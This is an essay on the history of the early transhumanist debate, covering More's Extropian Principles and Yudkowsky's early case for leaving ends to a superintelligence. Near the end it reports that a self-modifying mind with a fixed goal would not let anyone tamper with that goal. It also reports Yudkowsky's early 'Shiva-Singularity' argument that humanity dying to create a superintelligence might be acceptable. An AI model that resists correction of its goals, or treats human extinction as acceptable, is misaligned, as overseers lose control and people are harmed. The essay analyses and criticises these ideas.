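# Whether to describe a desirable future after the singularity or leave its goals open: the early transhumanist debate

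## The early transhumanist groups and the question that divided them

Transhumanism is the view that people may and should use technology to go beyond their present biological limits, so that they can live much longer, think better, and perhaps do without a human body. From the late 1980s to the late 2000s, a few small groups who held this view, mostly in the United States and partly in Europe, argued with each other in a magazine, at conferences, and above all on mailing lists. Many of them expected to see an intelligence greater than any human's within a few decades, but they disagreed about how much to say about the world that should follow. Some described it, while others refused because they thought nobody could foresee it, distrusted their own values, or thought a fixed ideal would stop progress. In 2004, one of those who had refused proposed instead to settle only the method for choosing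 the future.

### The ideas they shared

These groups took their idea of the singularity from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, an essay for a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He saw four routes to it: computers that "wake up", large networks that wake up together with their users, links between people and computers so close that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. The singularity therefore does not have to involve AI, though the people who later organized around it mostly bet on AI.

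Bostrom (2005), in *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, traced the first clear statement of this reasoning to the statistician I. J. Good in 1965. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and human intelligence would soon be far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". Such a mind is now usually called a superintelligence. Vinge warned against picturing it as a human mind run at high speed, and asked whether a dog's mind, run very fast for a thousand years, would ever produce a human insight.

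Eliezer Yudkowsky, a young American who wanted to build Good's machine and not just predict it, proposed a version that begins less intelligent than a human. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) called it a "seed AI", a program that can redesign itself, then use the improved design to redesign itself again. The *Singularitarian FAQ*, an introduction for newcomers edited by Gordon Worley, describes an AI that designs a processor twice as fast as its own, moves onto it, and therefore needs only half the time to design the next. If the first doubling takes a year, the second takes six months and the third takes three. The total time never reaches two years, while the speed grows past any limit. This is what Worley meant when he wrote of progress becoming "infinitely fast". The calculation is idealized, since it assumes that only thinking time slows the work down, that each doubling is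 no harder than the last, and that physics sets no limit on processor speed. Worley conceded that the matter was "not quite so simple".

Uploading is the transfer of a human mind to a computer. Bostrom described it in three steps. First, someone scans a brain in enough detail, perhaps by examining thin slices of it under powerful microscopes. Next, they use the scan to reconstruct the network of neurons and combine it with models of how each type of neuron behaves. Finally, they run this model on a powerful computer, where the mind would continue as software, with its memories and personality. Transhumanists disagreed about whether the upload would be the same person as the original.

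The last idea is the event horizon, which in physics is the boundary around a black hole from beyond which no light returns, so an outside observer sees nothing of the interior. Vinge had expressed a similar thought in *True Names and Other Dangers*, a book that came out before his 1993 essay. He wrote that when we create minds greater than our own, history reaches "a place where extrapolation breaks down and new models must be applied". Yudkowsky (2000) said in *The Singularitarian Principles* that he first met the word "singularity" in this passage. The event horizon idea is the strong reading of the passage, that humans can no more foresee what lies beyond the singularity than a dog could have foreseen human affairs.

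People mixed up these meanings then and have done so since. Yudkowsky (2001), *Re: What is the singularity?*, reposts a letter in which he complained that the word kept changing its meaning. It had begun as a mathematical term for a function that goes to infinity, moved on to black holes and what lies at their centers, and later stood for the point at which people can no longer make sense of what is coming. Now, he thought, it was drifting back to infinities. He kept to what he called the old definition, the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, which leaves open whether prediction fails.

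### From *Extropy* to the Singularity Institute

The first of the groups formed around Max More, a British philosophy student who had moved to the University of Southern California and changed his name from Max O'Connor as a reminder to keep improving. In 1988 he and a fellow graduate student who went by T. O. Morrow published the first issue of the journal *Extropy*, a word they used to mean the opposite of entropy. *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0* (Hughes, 2002) dates the group's email list to 1991, the Extropy Institute to 1992 and the first conference to 1994. More also wrote and kept revising the Extropian Principles, which called for progress without a final limit.

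McClellan (1995), in *The Tomorrow People*, a cover story for the London *Observer*, counted only about 360 paying members and another 500 people who followed the mailing list. The list mattered more than those figures suggest, because for several years it was where people interested in cryonics, nanotechnology or machine intelligence could find one another. Hughes reported that, in a poll of the list in early 2002, more than 80% of respondents were male and over half were under thirty. Most leaned libertarian, but they disagreed about whether libertarianism was part of the creed or just common among its followers. In October 1997 Nick Bostrom, then a young Swedish philosopher, suggested that support for something like anarcho-capitalism set Extropians apart from other transhumanists. Max More objected, and Bostrom (1997), in *Re: History of Transhumanism and Extropy*, withdrew the definition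 and apologized.

Bostrom wanted a broader and more academic organization for these ideas, so he founded the World Transhumanist Association with David Pearce, a British utilitarian. Bostrom dates the founding to early 1998, and Hughes dates it to 1997.

The people who cared most about the singularity soon wanted their own mailing list as well, and on April 5, 1999, Yudkowsky announced one on the Extropians list. The announcement, Yudkowsky (1999), *LIST: Singularitarians*, included a charter that limited members to practical efforts to bring the singularity about as fast as possible. The first topic it excluded was "Whether a future is desirable in principle". Yudkowsky called such questions "entirely legitimate" and sent anyone who wished to discuss them back to the Extropians. So from the start, the list's rules kept people who were working to cause the singularity from discussing there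 what it was for, though Yudkowsky wrote about ends at length elsewhere.

Yudkowsky published *The Singularitarian Principles* on January 1, 2000, when he was twenty. An older definition of "Singularitarian" covered anyone who advocated the idea that technology would cause a singularity. His definition instead requires a Singularitarian to believe that creating greater-than-human intelligence is desirable and to work toward it. The same day, he released version 1.0 of *The Plan to Singularity*, which set a target date of 2010 for a self-improving AI, and preferably 2005, because he feared that weapons built with nanotechnology would otherwise arrive first.

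The rest of that year's dates come from Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a wiki chronology. The first message on another mailing list, SL4, was sent on February 6. The name stood for "Shock Level Four". Yudkowsky explained in *Re: META: How many Transhumanist Moms and Dads?* that a person's shock level was meant to measure what no longer shocked them. Someone at level two, for instance, could think about exploring the galaxy without being shocked. On July 27, Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel (later Sabine Atkins) founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, with the stated mission to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". "Friendly" was Yudkowsky's term for an AI designed so that its effects on humans are good and stay good.

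The early transhumanist groups cooperated as well as argued. SL4 held its live chats on the Extropy Institute's server, and Yudkowsky thanked his hosts for this in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who ran the technical side of the company Webmind, had written a critical portrait of the Extropians, *The Extropian Creed* (2000). But when Yudkowsky published *Creating Friendly AI*, a book-length design for a safe AI, in 2001, the praise at the front included a comment from Goertzel, who called it the most intelligent writing about AI he had read in many years.

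Yudkowsky and Goertzel then disagreed more openly. Around May 2004 Yudkowsky published a proposal that he first called "collective volition" and later "coherent extrapolated volition" (CEV). It said that the AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and thought better, where those wishes agree. The same year Goertzel proposed a rival principle, Voluntary Joyous Growth, which aimed to maximize happiness, growth and choice together. The debate continued into 2005, and the computer scientist Bill Hibbard was among CEV's critics. The circle still remained small, and in 2007 Goertzel became director of research at Yudkowsky's institute.

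### The state of the texts

Quotations from these people need dates, because several of the early texts survive only as copies on other people's websites, and the date at the top is not always when the words were written. The extended edition of the *Principles* is dated January 1, 2000, but Yudkowsky last revised it on April 19, 2001, one day after the first release of *Creating Friendly AI*, and in it he treats Friendly AI as a recent invention that had complicated his view. He wrote that he had once been sure that "superintelligent meant super-ethical". He still thought this was probably true, but he no longer knew whether that ethics would look like kindness to humans. Dating the whole document to January 2000 would place his doubt more than a year too early.

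By September 2000, *The Plan to Singularity* opened with a note from its author marking large parts of it obsolete. In the note he retracts its strategies (an open-source project, a whole AI industry) but not its goal. According to Timelines, his opinions changed more deeply between 2000 and 2003, when he realized, among other things, that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality. The surviving copy of Worley's FAQ has a version number but no date.

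Some of the record is lost. The early Extropians list was for paying members, who were not allowed to copy its messages to outsiders, and nobody archived the first years. When another subscriber told Yudkowsky this, he compared it to the burning of a library (*Re: Nextropians*, 1999). Some of the surviving record is also unreliable. The charter of the Singularitarian list gives the list's launch date as "Sunday, March 11th, 1999", and Timelines repeats it, but March 11 was a Thursday that year. Yudkowsky's covering message gives the date as April 11, which was a Sunday.

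### Four things a person can leave open

"Leaving the future open" can mean at least four different attitudes, and much of the quarrel came from people who held one of them and mistook attacks on another for attacks on their own.

A person can leave open four things about the future: what will happen, what should happen, what goals programmers write into a machine, and what social rules people will live under. Vinge left open what will happen when he described science-fiction writers running into "an opaque wall across the future". Pearce was definite about what should happen. He wanted the abolition of suffering in humans and other animals, followed by "paradise engineering", in which redesigned creatures would be moved by differences between degrees of bliss instead of by pleasure and pain. *The Plan to Singularity* leaves what follows to the seed AI, which improves itself until "it can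 decide what to do next". More was both definite and open about social rules. He told McClellan in a 1995 interview that he wanted private owners for the oceans and the air, but also "a dynamic system that can keep reconfiguring itself".

Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. Someone who cannot predict the future can still prefer one outcome to another, and someone who is quite sure what a good world looks like can still decline to write it into a machine for fear of writing it badly.

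Worley's FAQ is the clearest case of a writer being both open and definite about the future. Worley wrote that "no one is really sure" what life will be like after the singularity. He compared it to the inside of a black hole, which we cannot see, and said that any attempt to simulate so different a world would be biased by our own sense of reality. A sentence or two later, he expected "general enlightenment and an end to pain and suffering", with people free to live forever or to die when they felt like it. These statements contradict each other as forecasts, but they fit together better if the second is an ideal stated as a forecast. There is some evidence for this reading, since Worley gave no argument for why suffering should end and elsewhere in the FAQ called the present chances of the singularity going wrong high. If so, he was unsure what would happen but knew what he wanted, including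 that people should decide for themselves when to die.

### The positions

The debate produced four answers. More and the Extropians advocated moving towards more intelligence, longer life and greater freedom, but would not name an end state. Until about 2000, Yudkowsky held that humans should create a greater intelligence and let it discover what is worth doing, and that any goal adopted before then was provisional. Pearce, and others with quite different preferences, thought that a movement seeking such power ought to say what a good future contains or which values it must serve. By 2004 Yudkowsky had become a critic of his earlier view, and he proposed the fourth answer, CEV, which tried to specify how the future should be chosen without stating what the choice would be.

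## The Extropian case for a direction without a final state

Max More made his case for progress without an end state in the Extropian Principles, which he first published in *Extropy* in May 1990 and revised for more than a decade. Version 3.11, *Principles of Extropy* (More, 2003), lists Perpetual Progress first. This principle sets goals that have no natural maximum. More wanted people to keep growing wiser and more capable, to live without a fixed limit on their lifespan, and to remove political, cultural, biological and psychological obstacles to their development.

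More's matching idea about society was "extropia", a word he coined as the alternative to "utopia", which he took to mean a perfect society that no longer changes. He used "extropia" in two ways. In the body of the 2003 text, it is an open framework in which individuals and voluntary groups form whatever institutions they like. In the summary near the top, it is "ever-receding stretch goals for society", which a society by definition never reaches, though it could have the framework now. More needed both ideas, because people in a free framework might never improve, and a government might pursue receding goals by force.

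The framework permits much that More disliked. More (1998), in *The Extropian Principles*, version 3.0, allowed for bureaucracies, hierarchical companies and restrictive private communities, as long as people joined by consent and remained free to leave. He ruled out theocracies and authoritarian or totalitarian states. More (1991), in *Order Without Orderers*, had already imagined people choosing among space habitats, some based on politics or religion and others on the kind of body their residents preferred. He cited the philosopher Robert Nozick, who had proposed a framework for many utopias instead of a single one.

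### Why nobody could draw up the plan

More's main argument, in the 1991 essay, comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek and starts from a distinction between two kinds of order. People design some orders, such as a car or a company's legal structure, and these can be no more complex than their designers can understand. Others, such as languages, living species and markets, grow without a designer out of many separate actions that follow common rules, and nobody has to understand the whole. More called this second kind spontaneous orders. He argued that because they have no purpose of their own, they can serve an enormous variety of purposes.

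A market coordinates the plans of billions of people. A planner doing the same job would need to know everything those people know, and More gave several reasons why this is impossible. People may refuse to tell the planner what they know. They may also be unable to, because much of a good producer's knowledge is tacit, such as a way of working or dealing with customers that she could not put into words. What people do tell the planner goes out of date. Governments, for example, publish figures for employment and national income and then have to revise them. Prices reflect people's knowledge without anyone having to collect it. A producer's tacit skill affects what she charges, and her customers need to know only the price.

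He then applied the argument to changing human beings. He argued that a government that cannot plan an industry would also plan people's development badly. If people try different modifications on themselves, they will discover things that would otherwise go unnoticed, and others can copy what works. He wanted only one restriction, that nobody interfere with anyone else's development, and he proposed abolishing the US Food and Drug Administration as a start.

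This argument has a gap for a group that expected superhuman minds. More claimed that planners would fail however much computing power they had, but his reasons are mostly about collecting information from people, and a superintelligence might not need to ask them for it. If a designed order can be only as complex as its designer can understand, a better designer can also manage a more complex one. In 1998 More made the narrower claim that no group of experts can control a society "composed of other individuals like themselves", which doesn't cover a planner far more capable than everyone else. More doubted that any singularity would come suddenly, so he could answer that enhanced people would make society more complex at the same time. Whether this answer works depends on how far ahead of them the planner is.

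Another of More's arguments applies to free individuals as much as to planners. It comes from the philosopher Karl Popper and from William Warren Bartley, who built on Popper's work. More (2013), in *The Philosophy of Transhumanism*, explained it by contrast with Descartes, who looked for an utterly certain foundation for all other knowledge. Bartley's view, "pancritical rationalism", is that no such foundation exists and people can do without one. They make conjectures and criticize them, and every conjecture stays open to question. In the 1998 Principles More extended this to institutions. If any institution may be a mistake, people must be free to criticize it and try something else. Reformers should therefore change institutions one at a time, with many experiments running at once. No blueprint for society can be final, because making it final would mean forbidding people from finding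 its mistakes.

Most of these steps are claims about knowledge: it is dispersed and partly tacit, any belief may be false, and many experiments reveal more than one does. A person could accept all of this and still favor a government that runs many local experiments and forces people to take part. To rule that out, More needs a claim about liberty. In 1991 he derived property rights from each person's right to self-ownership. In 2003 he wrote that coercing "mature, sound minds" is acceptable only in self-protection, not for their own good. He also gave one argument from knowledge, that compulsion "breeds ignorance" because it weakens the connection between what people choose and what happens to them. But that is only a reason to use compulsion sparingly. Doubt about our own judgment could equally well support caution about irreversible changes to the brain.

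### The quarrel over spontaneous order

More (1996) posted version 2.6 of *The Extropian Principles* to the Extropians list on July 25, 1996. It listed five principles: Boundless Expansion, Self-Transformation, Dynamic Optimism, Intelligent Technology and Spontaneous Order. He introduced them as the attitudes that people who called themselves Extropians shared "to various degrees".

The next day Robin Hanson, then at Caltech, wondered whether members did share More's attitudes. In *The Extropian Principles*, a reply under the same title, Hanson (1996) guessed that they mainly shared technical understanding and an excitement about thinking carefully about the future. He suggested surveying Extropians and a control group to see whether agreement with More's attitudes predicted who would take the name better than personality type or birth order did. More asked whether he was offering to run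 the survey, and said that he would rather broaden the appeal of the ideas than seek out people who already thought alike. Hanson answered that they had different goals, and that if most members, himself included, were not attracted to one of More's ideas, he had no interest in making that idea more popular.

Kurt Rongey, who agreed with most of the Principles, raised a related problem. He thought that if More had invented the definition of "extropian", it would remain More's invention until he surrendered it to a consensus. Rongey called this one of the problems of "trying to create a movement based on spontaneous order", since such a movement attracts people who react against central authority. More's reply the next day addressed other parts of the message, but his 1991 essay contains an answer. A spontaneous order can contain designed orders, as a market contains companies, so one man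 can write a creed without contradiction as long as other people can reject it or write their own. This doesn't answer Hanson, who was asking whether More's list accurately described the members.

Ben Goertzel challenged the idea of spontaneous order by asking why the state didn't count as one, since it had also emerged without anyone imposing it from outside. He also expected free markets to drift into monopolies, and gave Microsoft as an example. Tim Freeman replied that when things repeatedly reorganize and compete, the resulting order is likely to be good in some sense, but that states last too long and compete too little to qualify. Goertzel answered that this meant nothing until someone defined "good". He thought of a society as a system that can settle into several stable arrangements, some of which it will reach from a wide range of starting points. If a society tends to end up in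 one of them, that shows the arrangement is easy to reach, but not whether it is good.

More conceded that free markets may not produce the best result. He claimed only that they produce better results than any other known system, and said he saw no way to determine what a good result is except through the free choices of individuals contracting with one another. These claims do not fit together well. If a good result is whatever people freely contract for, markets produce good results by definition, and comparing them with other systems gives no evidence in their favor. More would need some other measure, such as wealth or length of life, to make the comparison count as evidence, and he would then have started to say what a good future contains.

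In August the argument moved to the meaning of "spontaneous order". Hal Finney, who had joined the list in August 1991, reread its oldest messages and found that the Principles had then included "Cooperative Diversity" where Spontaneous Order now stood. He thought the old name might be better, since in some sense everything that happens without a miracle is spontaneous, including governments. More answered that governments result from a kind of spontaneous order but are not examples of it, and that the term needed limits to mean anything. Sarah Marr asked whether he was setting those limits by what Extropians found desirable. More said he was not. He said Extropians like spontaneous orders because they are valuable for coordinating societies, but not all of them are good, and planned orders also have a major place. More had also suggested that "random circumstances" and "false beliefs" lay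 behind the rise of powerful governments. Peter McCluskey still did not see why either was inconsistent with spontaneous order, which is a fair question, since people also bring false beliefs to markets.

By September More had told the list that the discussion had made him reconsider and that it was "time to remove this as a Principle". Jeff Dee quoted the passage on September 18. Another subscriber, Hara Ra, sighed and called the principle a favorite.

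### How the Principles changed

More (1998) announced a draft of *Extropian Principles 3.0* in September 1998 and asked the list to criticize it. He said he had made the style more sober. He also increased the number of principles from five to seven. He built the two additional ones, Self-Direction and Rational Thinking, largely from paragraphs in Self-Transformation, and he replaced Spontaneous Order with Open Society.

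| | Version 2.6 (1995–96) | Version 3.0 (1998) | Version 3.11 (2003) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First principle | Boundless Expansion | Perpetual Progress | Perpetual Progress |
| Principle about society | Spontaneous Order | Open Society | Open Society |
| Economic system | The free market | None as an ultimate end | None as an ultimate end |
| Name for the ideal society | None | Extropia | Extropia, now also a receding goal |
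| What More said he did not specify | No such statement | Particular beliefs, technologies or conclusions | Particular beliefs, technologies or policies |
| End of the summary of the first principle | "Expanding into the universe and advancing without end" | The same | "Growing in healthy directions without bound" |

When More renamed the principle Open Society, he also changed its content. In version 2.6 he had written that the free market embodies spontaneous order, and he had listed democracy, along with tribalism, feudalism and authoritarianism, among the things "we are evolving away from". He thought people were moving towards a system in which autonomous agents share power and the economic network coordinates their plans. None of this is in version 3.0. More kept Hayek's point that experts cannot control a society, but he cut the next sentence, which recommended price signals as the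 alternative.

More also changed the reading list, adding Hayek, Popper and Bartley and dropping *The Libertarian Idea* by the philosopher Jan Narveson. He kept David Friedman's *The Machinery of Freedom*, which argues for a society without a state, among the first ten books. *The Principles of Extropy*, an anniversary essay by Cordeiro, a former director of the Extropy Institute, later reprinted the 2003 summary with the fifth principle under the heading "Open Society — Information and Democracy", although Extropians had earlier expected to outgrow democracy.

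More made two other changes in 1998 that affected how open the Principles were. He removed their only mention of the singularity, which he had described in version 2.6 as something that "some of us" expected. He also made them more demanding about belief. In 1996 Rongey had told him that he could not accept pancritical rationalism, because it seemed clear to him that "existence exists axiomatically", a phrase from the followers of the novelist Ayn Rand. More had reassured him that the Principles did not mention that theory and that a person could reach Extropian conclusions from Rand's axioms just as well. Two years later he added to the principle of Rational Thinking that all beliefs are fallible and that no single principle can be the standard of truth, which a person who thinks some axioms are undeniable cannot accept.

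In the 2003 revision, More mostly changed the tone. He replaced "Extropians seek" with "extropy means seeking" and invited readers to accept, modify or reject each principle separately. He also softened his 1998 claim that the coercive suppression of bad ideas is more dangerous than the ideas themselves, saying instead that it can be as dangerous.

### Emlyn's objection to "progress"

Between these two versions, in June 2000, a list member called Emlyn objected that the first principle added little to the others and was too simple about progress. The principle described progress partly as the removal of limits to "self-actualization and self-realization". Emlyn proposed keeping those terms and dropping the word "progress", because it made the text sound dogmatic.

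More agreed that the principles overlapped, and was already collecting notes for a version 4.0. But he thought the two terms "will not do at all", because they leave open what kind of self a person should realize. Someone could realize a self that excels at vicious destruction, or one that lives off other people in complete laziness. He wrote that progress is compatible with a huge number of ways of realizing oneself, "but not with all". He still found the word "progress" open enough to personal interpretation that he could not see why anyone would call it dogmatic. In the 2003 text, More dropped the two terms from the first principle and wrote of limits to "continuing development" instead.

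More was right that the terms excluded too little for his purposes. But the complaint is strange from someone who wanted to leave the future open, and it shows that he wanted this only within limits. He had a view about which lives were worth having more of, and he preferred "progress" because the word implied part of that view.

### Whether the direction is already a picture of the good

The obvious objection to More is that he did describe a future, one of markets, individual liberty and endless expansion, and left out only the details. This is hard to deny for version 2.6, in which he named the economic system, expected people to move into space, and ended by looking forward to posthumans who would be "potentially immortal, unlimited individuals". In the later versions, the objection applies differently to the framework than to the goals.

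More's open society would allow a village whose people want neither longer lives nor smarter children, because he held that individuals should decide for themselves how to change or whether to stay the same. He would not approve of the villagers' choice, though. In 1998 he wrote that Extropians choose "challenge over comfort" and regard timidity and stagnation as unworthy of them.

The framework works less well for people whose aims depend on how others live. Under More's rules, Pearce, who wanted to abolish suffering, could end his own and try to persuade others to end theirs, but he could not stop a person who chose to go on suffering. Someone who thinks nobody should own the oceans is in the same position if the oceans have private owners, as More wanted in 1995. An open society lets people choose their own lives, but it does not give them the same freedom to choose the conditions everyone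 shares, and many political and moral views are about those conditions.

The rule that people must be free to leave offers less protection if parents can design their children. In 1991 More left the design of children to the individuals having them and wanted the government to have no say. Parents in a strict community could then design children who would never want to leave. Everyone would be free to go, but nobody would, and the community would stay the same for as long as it lasted. This is much nearer to the static utopia that More rejected than to an extropia, but his rules about consent do not clearly forbid it. He could still object that such a community makes no progress, but that objection would rest on his goals, not on the framework alone.

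More later replied that critics had misread the project. In 2013 he wrote of the Principles that the goal "was not to specify particular beliefs, technologies, or policies". He argued that those who accuse transhumanists of wanting a utopia confuse continual improvement, which is perpetual change, with a final state of perfection, which is stasis. He had already told another critic on the list, Lyle Burkhead, in July 1996 that Extropianism had never claimed to be a complete philosophy. In June 2004 he wrote that extropian transhumanists see political and economic institutions as means to progress, so dogmatic loyalty to any one political doctrine is inappropriate.

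The reply answers the charge of utopianism, because More never told people to stop at any point and, from 1998 on, did not require them to support a particular economic system. It is less convincing as an account of what he had been doing all along. Version 2.6 ended by calling its contents "principles not only of belief but of action", and they included the free market. He dropped that commitment after others criticized it in public. Popper thought people should revise their beliefs in response to criticism, so More had no need to write later as if the aim had never changed. In 2013 he acknowledged that many and perhaps most transhumanists of the 1990s had been broadly libertarian. Some newcomers were still unsure about Extropianism's politics in February 2011, when Darren Greer asked in the list thread *Call To Libertarians* whether it had "a built-in political philosophy". Someone answered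 by explaining libertarianism, starting with personal rights and self-ownership.

More's reply does not answer the charge that he had a definite picture of the good, because the charge is about values and he discussed beliefs, technologies and policies instead. Giving a direction means ranking possible futures. He ranked greater intelligence above less, a longer life above a shorter one, and a person who keeps changing above one who is content. Someone who prefers contentment disagrees with him about what is good, not just about how to achieve it. This leaves open whether anyone could have made fewer such rankings, or none.

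More could say that his values were open to criticism like everything else. In 1998 he called the Extropian philosophy open to revision "according to science, reason, and the boundless search for improvement". But if the search for improvement is one of the standards for revising the philosophy, it is hard to see how a revision could reject that search. At about the same time, Yudkowsky was prepared to let a greater intelligence decide whether the search should continue.

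## The case for leaving the ends to a greater intelligence

Yudkowsky, like More, thought that people did not know enough to draw up a final plan for the future. More's remedy was to let many people keep experimenting, but Yudkowsky doubted that humans were intelligent enough to find out what is worth doing by any method. He thought they should build a mind that was. Building it would be their interim goal until the new mind discovered the real one.

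Yudkowsky (1999), in *Frequently Asked Questions About the Meaning of Life*, began by saying that humanity's role in the cosmos is "to become or create our successors". He reasoned that hardly anyone would deny that something smarter than us might evolve in a few million years, so people might as well accept that technology would produce it much sooner. He wrote that only knowledge and culture separate an internet executive from a hunter-gatherer, because the brain has not changed in fifty thousand years. He expected Good's intelligence explosion to follow once people could change the brain.

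This explains why he expected successors, but expecting something is not a reason to help it happen. He needed a separate argument for that, and the one he relied on in 1998 was quite different from his original one.

### From trust to an argument

Yudkowsky started out trusting intelligence. In *My Childhood Death Spiral* (2008), he recalled being told as a boy that intelligence has nothing to do with being a good person, which he took for denial. He had used his own intelligence to work out his ethics, and nobody could explain to a chimpanzee the Prisoner's Dilemma, a puzzle about when to cooperate. So it seemed obvious to him that superintelligence would "necessarily imply supermorality".

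In *Interim purpose*, an exchange he forwarded to the Extropians list in November 1996, Yudkowsky (1996) wrote that "The Powers will be ethical" and that he was more certain of this than of the sun rising the next day. ("Powers" was Vinge's word for superintelligences.) His correspondent, Tim Freeman, didn't question whether the Powers would deserve this trust. He accepted the singularity as the interim goal but thought people should make it as probable as possible, not as early as possible, since any suffering in the meantime was small compared with never getting there. Yudkowsky replied that the fastest path was also the most probable, because if the singularity didn't happen by 2035 it would never happen.

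By September 1998, in *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, Yudkowsky (1998) was still sure that the Powers would be ethical, but no longer sure that this would stop them from taking people apart for their atoms. He had noticed that his beliefs about the future kept matching his wishes, and he thought a good philosophy ought to contradict the person who holds it. Elsewhere that year, he admitted that he had called the Powers ethical without any idea what "ethical" meant.

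He now wanted an argument for building a superintelligence that would work even if he knew nothing about right and wrong. When Alejandro Dubrovsky asked on the list in December 1998 what his chain of logic was, Yudkowsky (1998) set it out in three steps:

1. Start with no goals and no values at all.
2. Either every goal has zero value, or at least one goal has some. If every goal has zero value, no choice is better than another, so that possibility contributes nothing to any decision. We can therefore act as if some goal has value, though we don't know which.
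3. A superintelligence could find out which goal it is, and would then do what is right. Building one is therefore valuable as a means to the unknown goal.

He hedged the third step, saying only that he could see no way to find the answer without a superintelligence, and that he could not see "anything else for a superintelligence to do" than what is right.

### What cancels out and what doesn't

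The second step calculates expected value in the usual way, by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. Suppose there is a 60% chance that nothing has value and a 40% chance that something does, and that a future which achieves it is worth 100. Suppose also that a superintelligence, if people build one, has a 50% chance of finding the valuable thing and bringing it about, and that people have a 10% chance of doing so without one.

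Building is then worth 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 50 = 20, and not building is worth 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. The 60% chance that life has no meaning adds zero to both totals, so only the 40% chance that it has meaning affects the choice. Building remains five times better at any probability of meaninglessness below 100%. At 99%, for example, the totals are 0.5 and 0.1.

The arithmetic is correct but incomplete. Changing the assumptions in the same example one at a time shows what it leaves out.

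| Assumption | Value of building | Value of not building |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing has value in the 60% case | 20 | 4 |
| Every outcome is worth 100 in the 60% case | 80 | 64 |
| The new mind has only a 5% chance of finding and doing what is right | 2 | 4 |
| In the 60% case people still want to live, and building costs them 40 | −4 | 4 |

Changing the second row doesn't affect the choice, since building still leads by 16. Yudkowsky used this point against his younger self in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, one of his autobiographical essays from 2008. He had thought of utility as a kind of substance that a meaningless universe would lack. But a case has no effect on the choice whenever all its outcomes are equally good, whether they all have zero utility or are all wonderful.

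So the step removes only the worlds in which no outcome is better than any other, and a world without objective morality doesn't have to be one of those. People in it might still much prefer living to dying. If their preferences count for something, the 60% case no longer cancels, and with the numbers in the last row it reverses the decision. (Someone could object that human preferences and objective value don't belong on one scale. That may be so, but then no sum can show that the first matters less.)

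In 1998 Yudkowsky disregarded those preferences because he assumed that moral questions have real answers, the same for every observer and independent of anyone's opinion. He expected these answers to be as strange as quantum physics. He argued that if the assumption was false, nobody could truly say he was wrong to do whatever he wanted, and he wanted to act as if it were true. But the same argument would permit everyone else to stop him.

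### Why the new mind was supposed to do what is right

The third row of the table shows how much the argument depends on the new mind's motives. Leaving the ends to a superintelligence doesn't help if it discovers what is worth doing and then does something else, so he needed to show that it would act on what it discovered.

One of Yudkowsky's two arguments was the "sovereignty of intelligence", which appears in *The Singularitarian Principles* under the heading "Intelligence". He wrote that nearly everyone in the past, including his own earlier selves, would have got the deepest questions wrong because they lacked arguments that people discovered later. He believed that at least as many fundamental arguments remained to be found as he had found already. In his view, anyone who argues against relying on intelligence is using an argument that earlier people could not have thought of, and so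 is relying on intelligence too. He concluded that if humanity is too young to know the ultimate grounds for making choices, it can only appreciate intelligence and try to get more of it.

This is a good argument against freezing the moral opinions of the year 2000, but a much weaker one for trusting whatever comes next. The people in his examples were all humans trying to answer roughly the same question, and more thought helped them because they wanted the answer. A mind that didn't care about the question could be far better at thinking without ever getting closer to acting well.

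The other argument addressed this gap. In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky (1998) imagined an AI with both arbitrary and rational goals and asked which would survive as it repeatedly redesigned itself. He thought the rational ones would, because they have a deeper justification and fit better with everything else the mind knows. He argued that arbitrary goals support themselves only by circular reasoning, so if they faded out at any stage they would not come back. He gave an 85% chance that, at least for AIs humans could design, rational goals were certain to win beyond some point. He mocked people who expected to go on enjoying chocolate after the singularity.

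He needed this confidence because he was so uncertain about everything else. He reduced the fate of humanity to three questions: whether the superintelligences would need our atoms, whether they would consider humans valuable, and whether they would upgrade us by force. If they needed our atoms and did not value us, we would die. He saw excellent arguments on both sides of all three questions and said the arguments changed every month. He said he didn't need to know the answers, because he had the interim goal.

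A goal can last without a justification, though the survival argument assumes it can't. A mind considering a new version of itself has to judge that version somehow, and the obvious way is to ask how well it would serve the mind's current goals. A mind that wants paperclips, and understands what it is doing, would therefore reject a redesign that wanted something else. Yudkowsky came to accept this, and wrote in 2004 that a self-modifying mind of this kind, with a fixed goal, won't let anyone tamper with the goal.

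He also had an answer to the philosophers' objection that a statement about what ought to be can follow only from other such statements, not from pure logic. As he recalled in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, he compared it to the argument that every real thing must come from another real thing, which would prove that nothing exists. Since something does exist, he thought the moral version must fail too, for reasons beyond human understanding. He suspected that the answer involved consciousness and perhaps undiscovered physics, and he thought the feeling of pleasure was among the things most likely to be good in themselves. The comparison shows that the objection might be wrong, but not that a solution exists or that every mind that found one would care.

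### The Shiva-Singularity

Yudkowsky openly acknowledged that the argument does not require humanity to survive. Under "Solidarity", the *Principles* describes a "Shiva-Singularity", named after the Hindu god of destruction, in which we somehow know that any superintelligence will exterminate us. Yudkowsky wrote that all of humanity might share even this as a goal, since dying in the creation of something better seemed to him "significantly less pointless" than dying of old age or in a war fought with nanotechnology.

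He did not want this outcome. He hoped for what he called the Apotheosis, endless growth in mind and character for every human being, and wrote that he would like his four grandparents, all still alive, to be there for it. But in *Dreams of Transcendence*, Yudkowsky (1999) distinguished serving the ultimate good from his hopes about what it would turn out to be. In the *Principles* he refused to hope for an Apotheosis that went against the ultimate good. In his view, if superintelligences found that humans had no value, they might be right, and humans intelligent enough to follow the reasoning would agree and commit suicide.

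His main argument for accepting the risk was that there was no safe alternative. He argued that someone will eventually build either a superweapon or a superintelligence, that people can only influence which comes first, and that a superintelligence can at least have a conscience. If people waited, he said, many of those now living would die of old age, and the force needed to impose a delay would drive the work into secrecy, probably among rogue states or terrorists. In 1998 he had pointed out that humanity is certain to die within a billion years anyway, and asked whether it would be so horrible if it died "giving birth to something greater".

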